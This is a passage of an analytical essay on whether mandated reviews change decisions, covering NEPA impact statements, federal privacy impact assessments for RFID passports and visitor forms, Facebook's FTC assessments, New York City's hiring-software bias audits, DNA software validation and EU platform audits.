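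Other early changes leave even less evidence. The 2004 review cites evidence that an effective assessment system deters developers from proposing the worst projects, but acknowledges that this effect is extremely difficult to quantify. The blog post *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes a study of energy project litigation by Bennon and Wilson, who observed that sponsors and opponents settle many important questions in private negotiations, sometimes before anyone has sued. Databases of published court opinions contain little about these agreements, so any resulting changes are also hard to trace.

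### What people learned in three English cases

An assessment might also affect later decisions by changing what people know or care about. Cashmore, Bond and Cobb (2007), in *The Contribution of Environmental Assessment to Sustainable Development*, looked for such effects in three English projects: filling old mines beneath a World Heritage Site with concrete, building 30 offshore wind turbines, and cleaning up a former chemical weapons site. They interviewed 29 people, including developers, regulators and members of the public. The authorities approved all three projects, at least two with dozens of conditions.

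Surveys for the wind farm assessment showed that the regional population of the common scoter, a sea duck, was about 100 times larger than anyone had thought, and authorities reclassified it as internationally important. At the mines, one member of the public spent around 30 hours a week studying the project and European environmental law, and later used this knowledge to challenge a decision about an unrelated development. Neither effect would appear in a study that measured only whether the assessment changed the decision on the project.

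Cashmore and colleagues also reported changes in attitudes and values, but they separated these from learning. Residents near the mines learned that they lived beside internationally important bat colonies, but many regarded the bats as an unwelcome obstacle to making the mines safe.

These cases are good evidence that an assessment can teach people things that outlast the project. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose well-resourced assessments that were likely to produce a wide range of effects. Supporters of assessment should also be careful about using such benefits to excuse a poor record on decisions, because almost any long public process will teach somebody something, and a survey of sea ducks would cost less on its own.

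### Long statements and the fear of lawsuits

Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found two common complaints about assessments in Brazil. Businesses and economic officials objected to the time and cost of environmental licensing, and activists objected that it failed to protect the environment. These complaints can both be true, since a review can be expensive and have no effect.

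In the United States, the main explanation for the length of environmental impact statements is fear of litigation. Karkkainen argued that agencies protect themselves by substituting quantity for quality, which produces long, expensive documents from which readers learn little. This is a sensible response to the way courts work. A judge can easily see that a statement failed to discuss a species of fish, but it is much harder to show that the agency gave the species too little thought. Adding ten pages about the species therefore reduces the legal risk, whether or not any official reads them.

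The length of the California statements fits this explanation. After Ulibarri and colleagues removed the appendices and references, the median draft had 475 pages and the median final statement had 520. The longest final statement had 2,631. Agencies usually added pages between draft and final, but the balance of subjects stayed about the same. Some of the extra pages may have answered reasonable questions, so we can't tell how many were defensive.

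Defenders of NEPA reply that lawsuits are rare. The Stegner Center at the University of Utah puts the share of NEPA decisions that end in litigation at 0.5 percent. The figure counts against the claim that environmental groups sue over everything, but it includes huge numbers of routine exemptions that nobody would bother to challenge. Agencies complete only hundreds of full impact statements a year, and district courts have typically received dozens of new cases about them, so the sponsor of a large pipeline faces a risk much higher than 0.5 percent. Preparing a shorter environmental assessment does not remove that risk. Of 32 substantive NEPA cases from 2025 that the National Association of Environmental Professionals reviewed, 15 involved environmental assessments and 12 involved full statements.

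The threat of litigation also had benefits, however. On Taylor's account, it made engineers listen to biologists. It also helped make writing the full statement unpleasant enough that agencies would reduce a project's environmental damage to avoid it. Courts could not easily produce these benefits without also encouraging agencies to write some unnecessary pages, though they could have been more willing to overlook trivial omissions.

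### What the Supreme Court and the government removed

The Supreme Court took the complaint about delay seriously in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found the statement inadequate because the board had not fully studied the effects of drilling more oil in Utah and refining it elsewhere.

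All eight participating justices disagreed with the lower court. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time and place from the railroad, and that judges owe agencies substantial deference. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for five justices, which summed up the principle of judicial review under NEPA in one word, "Deference". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court need not always cancel an approval while the agency corrects a mistake.

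The decision makes it safer for an agency to write a shorter statement, but also to leave out something important. If a railroad's main purpose is to carry oil, producing and burning that oil may have larger effects than laying the track. The Court answered that the board does not regulate drilling or refining. This is a reasonable limit on one agency's work, but officials may now approve a series of connected projects without anyone having to assess their combined effects.

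The Council on Environmental Quality repealed its regulations at about the same time. The law firm Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces the repeal to a 2024 appeals court opinion that the council had no power to issue binding rules, and to an order from President Trump in January 2025. The repeal took effect in April 2025, and the council made it final in January 2026. Federal agencies now rely mainly on their own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

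The repeal matters because the familiar steps came largely from the regulations. NEPA's original text required a detailed statement and comments from other government agencies with relevant expertise, but did not mention scoping, a public draft or a record of decision. The rule against using a statement to justify an earlier decision also came from the council. Individual agencies can keep any of these requirements. The Coalition to Protect America's National Parks objected that the new procedures change whether and when the public may comment. Earthjustice and other groups complained that 16 agencies had announced revisions together and allowed only 30 days for comments on several hundred pages. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) described the repeal as a long-overdue cure for slow permitting.

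Congress had already begun to shorten the process. In 2023 it limited the main text of an environmental impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex proposal, and in 2025 it let project sponsors pay a fee for faster review. In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) called 2025 the start of the most consequential retrenchment in the law's history.

These reforms may well produce shorter, more readable statements, but they should also weaken two of the ways NEPA seems to have changed projects. A staff biologist has less influence over an engineer if judges are less likely to stop the work. And if a full statement is quicker to write and carries less legal risk, the highway department has less reason to give up eight acres of wetland to avoid writing one.

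## Privacy impact assessments: two agencies, one technology

Congress loosely modeled the privacy impact assessment on NEPA's environmental statement, but courts never enforced it as they did NEPA. An agency that wrote a poor assessment had little to fear from outsiders, so if some agencies still wrote good ones, the reasons were probably internal. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, looked for those reasons by comparing two federal departments that assessed similar radio chips at about the same time, with very different results.

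The chips use radio frequency identification (RFID), which lets a scanner read a chip's data without touching it. The State Department wanted to put them in American passports, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in the forms that foreign visitors carry as part of US-VISIT, a program that records when visitors enter and leave the country.

### A duty with little supervision

Bolten told agencies to send their assessments to his office, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which could have policed them. Bamberger and Mulligan found that it did little. President Clinton had appointed a chief counselor for privacy at OMB, but President Bush did not keep the position, and the work fell to a policy analyst with little power to challenge an agency. Congress was no more attentive. By late 2007, only two hearings had included any sustained discussion of privacy assessments.

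Outsiders had few ways to intervene. The law gave them no chance to comment while an agency was writing its assessment, and in 2006 a federal judge let one agency keep its drafts secret. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had yet challenged an assessment in court. When a privacy group later sued over a missing assessment, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the group lacked standing.

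DHS did the more thorough work, even though it had the weaker obligation under the E-Government Act. Bolten defined an "individual" as a citizen or permanent resident, which left agencies free to decide whether to assess systems holding data on other foreigners. State was planning a passport for citizens, so it had to do an assessment. DHS was tracking foreign visitors and could arguably have skipped the assessment, although it cited the act when it published its first one in January 2004.

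### The passport and the visitor's form

In February 2005 the State Department proposed a passport with a chip that would hold the information printed on the data page and a digital copy of the photograph. Its privacy assessment consisted of seven paragraphs on a page and a half. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, it did not mention RFID, identify any risk or discuss an alternative.

The department's staff had been discussing at least one risk, "skimming" (the unauthorized reading of a chip), since January 2003, according to records later released under the Freedom of Information Act. But the department did not order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after it had finished the assessment. In the proposed rule, it argued that the data did not need encryption because the same information was visible on the printed page. This argument was weak because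 a thief has to open a passport to read the page but might read an unprotected chip through the closed cover. Even learning that the carrier was American could help someone choose a target.

The State Department left out steps that the guidance required, so this was not quite ritualized compliance. Bamberger and Mulligan thought it quite possible that the department had never carried out a full assessment.

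For US-VISIT, Bamberger and Mulligan count two assessments, of 8 and 33 pages, although their introduction gives the total as 48 pages. The assessments described how data would move through the system and who could see it, and identified privacy threats and measures to reduce them. The department's chief privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, who wanted to know, for example, how visitors could get mistakes corrected and how long the government would keep their data. Bamberger and Mulligan report that later assessments and the program's final design reflected such concerns.

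| | State's passport | DHS's visitor form |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the chip | Name, nationality, birth details, photograph | A number linked to a DHS database |
| Who had to read it | Border officers in every country | American border readers |
| Assessments | Seven paragraphs | 8 and 33 pages in 2004, and an update in July 2005 |
| Senior privacy official | An assistant secretary with other duties | A full-time chief privacy officer |
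| Result | Issued with added safeguards | Dropped after a failed test |

According to GAO's *Border Security*, it was the July 2005 update that addressed the test of the chips. The January 2004 assessment covered the program's initial launch, and the September 2004 assessment its extension to more visitors and border crossings. Bamberger and Mulligan were therefore partly comparing State's assessment of a chip with DHS's assessment of a much larger system for identifying visitors.

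Still, the July update was better than anything State published. It addressed the risk that a stranger might identify someone as a foreign visitor from the format of the tag's number, or use the tag to follow a person around. To counter this, the department chose an unrecognizable number and a short radio range. It also published the update before the field test, though after completing a feasibility study. But EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, disputed the department's claim that nobody could use the number to identify the holder as a visitor.

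State also had less freedom than DHS. A passport has to work at every country's border, so State followed specifications from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, which required a radio chip and set its data format. DHS could put only a number on its tag because American officials would look it up in an American database, which border officers in other countries could not do. Better privacy staff at State might have demanded a shielded cover two years earlier, but they probably could not have copied the DHS design.

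### How the passport got its safeguards

The State Department added important protections after finishing its assessment. Its final rule, *Electronic Passport* (2005), records 2,335 public comments on the proposal, 98.5 percent of them negative. Security or privacy was the main concern in 2,019 of the comments. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2005), joint comments from advocacy groups, called the danger to travelers' privacy unjustifiable.

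The comment period ended in early April 2005. By April 29, according to InformationWeek's *E-Passport Makers Hail U.S. Retreat*, the department had decided to add security measures. In October it announced two measures. The first was material in the cover and spine to block skimming while the passport was closed or nearly closed. The second was Basic Access Control, which requires a reader to scan a line of text printed inside the passport before the chip will release its data. The chip and the reader then encrypt their communication.

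The State Department wrote that it added these measures to address the concerns in the comments. But the aviation organization's working group had also recently adopted Basic Access Control as a best practice, and government scientists had tested materials that could block skimming. We can't separate the effect of the comments from these other influences. The assessment is an unlikely cause, because it had identified no problem for the safeguards to solve.

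The critics could comment because State was changing its passport regulations, which required a public comment period. When an agency only buys a computer system, there may be no such period, and Bamberger and Mulligan point out that the public may not see an assessment until after the purchase. They also argue that late comments tend to produce only minor changes. Here, State added a shield and a lock but did not reconsider its choice of a radio chip. Commenters who preferred a chip that had to touch the reader learned that the aviation organization had already ruled it out.

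### What was different inside Homeland Security

Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations for the better assessments at DHS. One is the position of its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. The 2002 law that created the department required it to have such an officer, and hers was the first privacy post at any federal agency to be required by statute. Kelly reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge, and sat on his senior leadership team.

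The statute required the officer to prepare an annual report to Congress but was unclear about whether anyone could edit it first. Kelly interpreted this as broadly as she could. She kept the department and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments and most of its reports, and used the prospect of reporting to Congress as leverage over her colleagues. At State, the assistant secretary for administration handled privacy along with other duties, and that post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005. Some of State's career privacy staff had impressive experience, but none had authority comparable to Kelly's.

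The second explanation is expertise. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had worked on privacy in business, and wanted privacy officers inside the department's operating units. US-VISIT had one. A privacy officer who works with the engineers can question a design early in its development. Privacy offices in other agencies had mostly grown out of the offices that handled records requests, whose staff knew disclosure rules but had less experience judging technology.

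The third explanation is an outside body, the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee, which Kelly also persuaded Ridge to create. Nearly all its members came from business and universities, and only one was a privacy advocate. It met four times a year in public and could call in officials from across the department to explain their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research suggesting that people think more carefully when they must justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know.

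### How well these explanations hold up

Two cases cannot show which of the three conditions mattered, or whether any of them did. DHS was also a new department whose routines were still forming, and its privacy officer had the support of the department's head. Part of the account comes from an interview with Kelly, who was assessing her own office's approach and thought it had worked. Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary.

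The advisory committee could not have improved the two 2004 assessments on which the comparison mainly rests, because DHS did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee could have influenced the July 2005 update on the chips.

A strong privacy office did not ensure that DHS assessed every project. Under the same office, the department produced long assessments for one project but developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks, as GAO reported in March 2007. DHS later suspended ADVISE after outside scrutiny.

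It is also hard to credit the assessments with ending the chip program. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy process contributed greatly to the scrutiny that led the department to abandon it, but GAO's *Border Security* gives more basic reasons. The department hoped to read 70 percent of the tags in vehicles leaving the country, but managed 14 percent at one crossing in Washington State and 4 percent at another in New York. Congress had also required a way to confirm that the person leaving was the person who had entered. A tag in a paper form could not do this, since someone else could carry the form across the border.

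According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update*, the test ended in November 2006 and the department shut down its database. Secretary Michael Chertoff explained the decision to Congress by saying the test had proved "unsuccessful", as American City & County's *US-VISIT abandons use of RFID tags to track foreign visitors* reported. The test would have failed even if the chip had posed no privacy risks.

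The assessments may have affected the design before then. But Bamberger and Mulligan do not describe an earlier version of the chip that the privacy office changed, so we don't know whether DHS would have used a bare number anyway. Their study is good evidence that DHS took the analysis more seriously than State did, but weaker evidence that the analysis changed the decision.

They also worried that the department's success depended too much on Kelly. She left in September 2005, and the job had no permanent holder for ten months before going to someone with less experience in privacy policy. Yet GAO's *DHS Privacy Office* (2007) found that recent assessments were considerably better than those from two or three years earlier. Unlike the earliest ones, they included separate analyses of matters such as how long the department would keep data and who would receive it.

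GAO credited the office's standard template and its written guidance, which had become more demanding. This suggests that good procedures can outlast the person who introduced them. But GAO judged the documents, not the systems they described.

Privacy officials also told GAO that the threat of losing funds had encouraged the department's units to complete assessments, because the department had to state on OMB's budget form whether each major system had one. So there was some outside pressure, even if OMB showed little interest in what the assessments contained.

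### The trouble with counting assessments

By the government's count, State was doing far better than DHS in fiscal year 2006. State reported assessments for 151 percent of the systems that needed one, an impossible result that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology. DHS had no complete and current assessment for 76 percent of its systems, compared with 16 percent across the government.

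Part of the explanation is that DHS had begun to search for systems that needed an assessment. It required every system's owner to answer six questions about whether the system held personal information. As a result, according to GAO, the number known to need an assessment rose from 46 in fiscal 2005 to 143 in fiscal 2006. The department published only 25 assessments that year, and each took about six months to write and approve. DHS would have had a better score if it had searched less thoroughly. But the search does not excuse the result, because most of the systems DHS knew needed an assessment still went without one.

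The uneven output within DHS gives some support to placing privacy officers in operating units. Of the 11 units that had published assessments, the three with their own privacy officers produced 57 percent of the assessments. These units may have received officers because they handled so much personal data, in which case they would have produced more assessments anyway. But GAO noted that several units without officers, including the border agency and the Coast Guard, also ran many programs that dealt directly with the public.

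In *Passport Files*, testimony to the Senate for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Schwartz (2008) complained that official ratings depended only on how many privacy assessments a department had completed, not on their quality. DHS had received a "good" rating and State a "satisfactory" one. State's inspector general had just investigated how employees and contractors came to browse celebrities' passport files, and found that the privacy assessment for the passport records system appeared to contradict what investigators saw, particularly on sharing data with DHS.

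Schwartz also testified that even agencies that wrote detailed assessments too often finished them after approving the project. His organization campaigns for privacy and had criticized State for years, so its general verdict warrants some caution, but later government reviews found the same problem. In 2016 GAO reported that an FBI unit had begun running face-recognition searches for investigators in 2011, but the Justice Department did not publish a privacy assessment of that work until 2015, too late to influence the decision to start.

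GAO reviewed 24 federal agencies in 2022 and found that they generally had policies for privacy assessments, but that they did not always begin assessments early enough to affect decisions and their privacy offices did not always know about every system holding personal data. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to have a senior official whose primary duty is privacy. This suggestion supports Bamberger and Mulligan's first explanation, but it rests largely on what officials and experts thought would help. GAO did not measure whether agencies with such an official made different decisions.

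### Privacy staff inside companies

Bamberger and Mulligan later interviewed corporate chief privacy officers. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they argued that powerful officers in some American companies had made privacy part of how their firms designed products, and had gone beyond what the law required. Ari Waldman suspected that the officers' accounts were too favorable. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and other people who built the products, as well as lawyers who wrote privacy notices. They described privacy as a narrow concern that barely affected design.

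Both sets of interviews could be accurate, because a chief privacy officer may have a sincere and sensible policy that never reaches the person writing the code. If so, the second condition at DHS, experts who work alongside the engineers, may matter more than the officer's rank. But neither study used a random sample. Privacy officers have an interest in describing their work as effective, and engineers may not know about a risky product that the privacy staff persuaded managers to drop.

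In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman connected his findings to Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance. He argued that companies, and the vendors that sell them compliance software, were treating completed assessments, written policies and training records as if they were privacy protection. Laws that require a company to document its judgment are especially vulnerable to this, since a product manager can fill in a form without seriously discussing whether to collect the data. Waldman's evidence shows how this happens in the companies he studied, but not how many companies do it.

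### The Facebook assessments

Facebook's case shows that an outside review can miss a serious failure. Facebook agreed to an order settling charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made final in 2012. The order required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers as the assessor.

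The firm's report for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data about millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The researcher had collected the data through an app, using access that Facebook then allowed outside developers. The public learned the scale of the transfer in 2018.

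In a 2018 analysis, Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, argued that such reviews were wrongly called audits. The company described its own privacy controls, and the assessor could rely heavily on management's statements about them. This allows means-ends decoupling, because a company can follow every control it lists while its business exposes users in ways that none of them address. The company also paid the assessor, but we can't tell from the published report whether that influenced the assessor's conclusion.

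The FTC seems to have thought the method was at least part of the problem. In 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order, under which assessors must gather facts and run tests themselves and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers tell them. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The earlier report had been clean, but the difference can't be attributed to the new method alone, because the assessor, the rules and the company's program had all changed.

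### What Europe added

European law includes several safeguards that Bamberger and Mulligan thought American agencies lacked. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, an organization must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. It must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the organization may not tell the officer how to do the job. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organization can't reduce, the organization must consult the regulator, which can prohibit the activity. The law does not require the organization to publish the assessment.

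These rules are stronger than section 208, but researchers know little about whether they change decisions. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024) reviewed 45 studies of privacy assessments in practice, from Europe and elsewhere. Only four were quantitative, some results contradicted one another, and many of the interview studies had weaknesses in their methods.

Evidence from individual cases is mixed. In 2020, the British government rushed to launch its coronavirus contact-tracing program and later admitted that it had done so without an assessment, although the European rules still applied in Britain and strictly required one.

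The Dutch government had more success with an assessment of Microsoft Office published in 2018. Its consultants examined the data that the software sent to Microsoft and identified eight high risks to users' privacy. The government was negotiating for about 300,000 official computers, and Microsoft agreed to change both the software and the contract. The assessors had tested the product themselves, and the customer could threaten to take a lot of business elsewhere.

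## Audits already required by algorithm and platform laws

An audit law can fail because organizations avoid the audit, because the audit measures the wrong thing, or because nobody has to act on the result. Laws on automated systems are recent, but researchers have already found signs of all three, mostly in audits of hiring software in New York City. Their evidence comes from counts, interviews and close reading of published reports, so it describes the audits much better than their effects.

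### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as a program that scores job applications. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The employer also chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have a financial stake in the outcome.

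The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these, such as Black women. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest group's share. A ratio of 1 means the two groups did equally well.

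Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The city keeps no public register of audits, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law or wasn't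 covered by it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) gave this situation its name and looked at how often it arises. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. After the researchers verified the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes, they had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

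These counts do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law, because some probably used no such software and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs in warehouses or restaurants.

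Some employers also seem to have kept their audits private. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, whereas publishing an impact ratio below 0.8 could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case. *Null Compliance* reports that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but the auditors interviewed thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level.

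Unfavorable results sometimes reached the public. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find, and had 116 by November 2024. Of these, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is not directly comparable with nine out of 386, because a single audit contains many ratios, but it suggests that fear of lawsuits was not the only reason so few employers posted audits.

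*Auditing Work*, the companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. It concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Sixteen interviews can't establish how most companies reasoned, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the city's rules. Still, the explanation fits the 23 employers that claimed the law did not apply to them.

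The city did little to find out which of these claims were true. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that a company uses a tool have no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's enforcement. His staff examined 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

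The 17 cases are only possible violations, but the difference still suggests that the department's low count reflected weak checking more than good behavior. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They wrote for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

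### A reassuring ratio from a biased process

An employer can do everything the law requires and still publish a misleading number. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company. A tool scores all of them, and the company interviews the 100 with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | |
| Scored above the median | 255 (51%) | 245 (49%) | 0.49 ÷ 0.51 = 0.96 |
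| Interviewed | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43 |

Women who applied were less than half as likely as men to get an interview, but the audit reports a ratio of 0.96, which looks excellent. The auditor correctly compared scores at the median, as the law requires, but the company's cutoff for interviews is much higher. To find the problem, the auditor would have to know that cutoff, which may differ at another company using the same tool.

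Equal ratios, even when calculated at the right point, do not show whether a tool judges applicants' qualifications accurately, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) note in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The required calculation also ignores age and disability, so a tool that marks down every older applicant could have perfect ratios.

The published audits had more basic problems too. Gerchick and colleagues found one that used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it could not evaluate the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when they have too little real data, and 16 percent of the audit reports did. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often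 excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

Missing information about applicants is probably the most serious of these problems. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28 percent could have been below 0.8. The true figure is unknown, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about a report that may show only a single reassuring ratio.

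Some companies nevertheless described the results as proof of fairness. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features. Critics call this "audit washing", or using an audit to make an inadequate system look trustworthy. It differs from ritualized compliance because it concerns the impression an audit gives outsiders. However, an auditor who conscientiously calculates the wrong ratio can produce both.

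Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells auditing software, suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small share of audited tools by running them together with the developers and auditors. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and would probably have caught the random scores. But it would not correct the ratio in the invented example, because a second auditor who followed the same rules would also get 0.96.

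### DNA software that met its standard

Crime laboratories provide a more detailed example of tests that meet a standard without serving its purpose. When a sample contains DNA from several people, many laboratories analyze it with probabilistic genotyping software. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. A laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it in criminal cases. In 2020 a forensic standards board published requirements for these tests, known as ASB 018, and laboratories have cited compliance with them to persuade judges to admit the software's results.

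Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied five test reports from four laboratories. From the standard and its accompanying factsheet, they inferred that the tests were mainly meant to find the software's limits, so that laboratories would not use it on samples it could not handle reliably. They then checked each report against the standard's requirements, reading ambiguous wording as leniently as possible. All five reports could count as compliant, but none used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

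Laboratories' tests of the analyst's role show how this could happen. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed DNA to the sample, and a wrong estimate can greatly affect the result. In one of New York City's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. But in their tests, laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. The standard allowed this because it had separate requirements to "address" accuracy and to evaluate the analyst's inputs, but did not require laboratories to measure how often an analyst's mistake would lead to a wrong answer.

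The laboratories also rarely said beforehand what error rate would be unacceptable. Maryland's report found that the software missed true contributors in up to 16 percent of comparisons and concluded that it had performed "as expected". A New York report described false matches as "not a failure" of the software. This is close to means-ends decoupling, since the laboratories ran the tests but learned little from them about when to stop trusting the software.

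Clear limits could have affected court rulings. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another case, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favor of admitting the evidence, much as judges in Edelman's research came to accept an employer's grievance procedure. A vague standard can therefore do harm if it reassures a judge who would otherwise have asked harder questions.

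All five reports concerned the same program, STRmix, which its makers say 91 American laboratories use. Three were older than the standard, and only one claimed to follow it. The study is therefore good evidence that the standard permits weak tests, but not that it caused them or that most laboratories run them. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, so they know it unusually well but also have a professional interest in the dispute.

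### After a bad result in New York

Local Law 144 relies on publicity, rather than a minimum ratio, to discourage biased tools. Applicants were meant to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would lead employers to demand better ones. This required applicants to find and understand the audits, but the Cornell students often failed to find them within half an hour. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. An auditor who discovers serious bias can advise the client to fix it, but the law requires only the report.

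Avoidance, poor measurement and the lack of consequences need different remedies. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would make the audit harder to avoid, but an auditor could still compare applicants at the wrong point on the scale. Even a better calculation would achieve little if employers could ignore the result.

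Banning tools with ratios below 0.8 would attach a consequence to the audit result. But like the penalty in the earlier model release example, a ban would give employers a reason to want a lenient auditor or favorable data, so the city would also need to control who chooses the auditor and the data.

### Platform audits in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to avoid an audit. The audit requirement in Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services by name, so a company cannot decide for itself that the law does not cover it.

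Each company must hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties under the act. Those duties include handling users' complaints, disclosing who paid for advertisements, and assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an auditor may serve for no more than ten consecutive years, and that fines for breaking the act can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, while FTI Consulting audited X.

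The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Negative opinions were common in the first reports, which companies published in November 2024. Under the Commission's rules, one failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breaks one minor rule gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks most of them. The negative opinions therefore show that auditors paid by the companies were willing to report some breaches, but not that they reported the most serious ones.

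A company that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe what it will do instead. It must then publish this response with the audit. New York's employers have no comparable duty.

The company's response still doesn't prove that the audit changed anything, because the company wrote it, just as federal agencies write the answers in their own privacy assessments. The next year's auditor can at least check whether the company kept its promises.

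The quality of these audits depends heavily on the auditor's benchmark. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that the European act and New York's law both set rules about who could be an auditor. But they found no agreement on how to perform an algorithm audit and warned that quality would be inconsistent. They worked for BABL AI, a firm that conducts such audits, so they had practical experience of the problem but also their own method to promote.

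The Commission has issued detailed rules on audit methods, but some duties are inherently hard to audit. The act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaint form, but judging whether the platform has done enough to protect teenagers is much harder. If the auditor accepts the company's own definition of enough, a positive opinion means only that the company met its own target.

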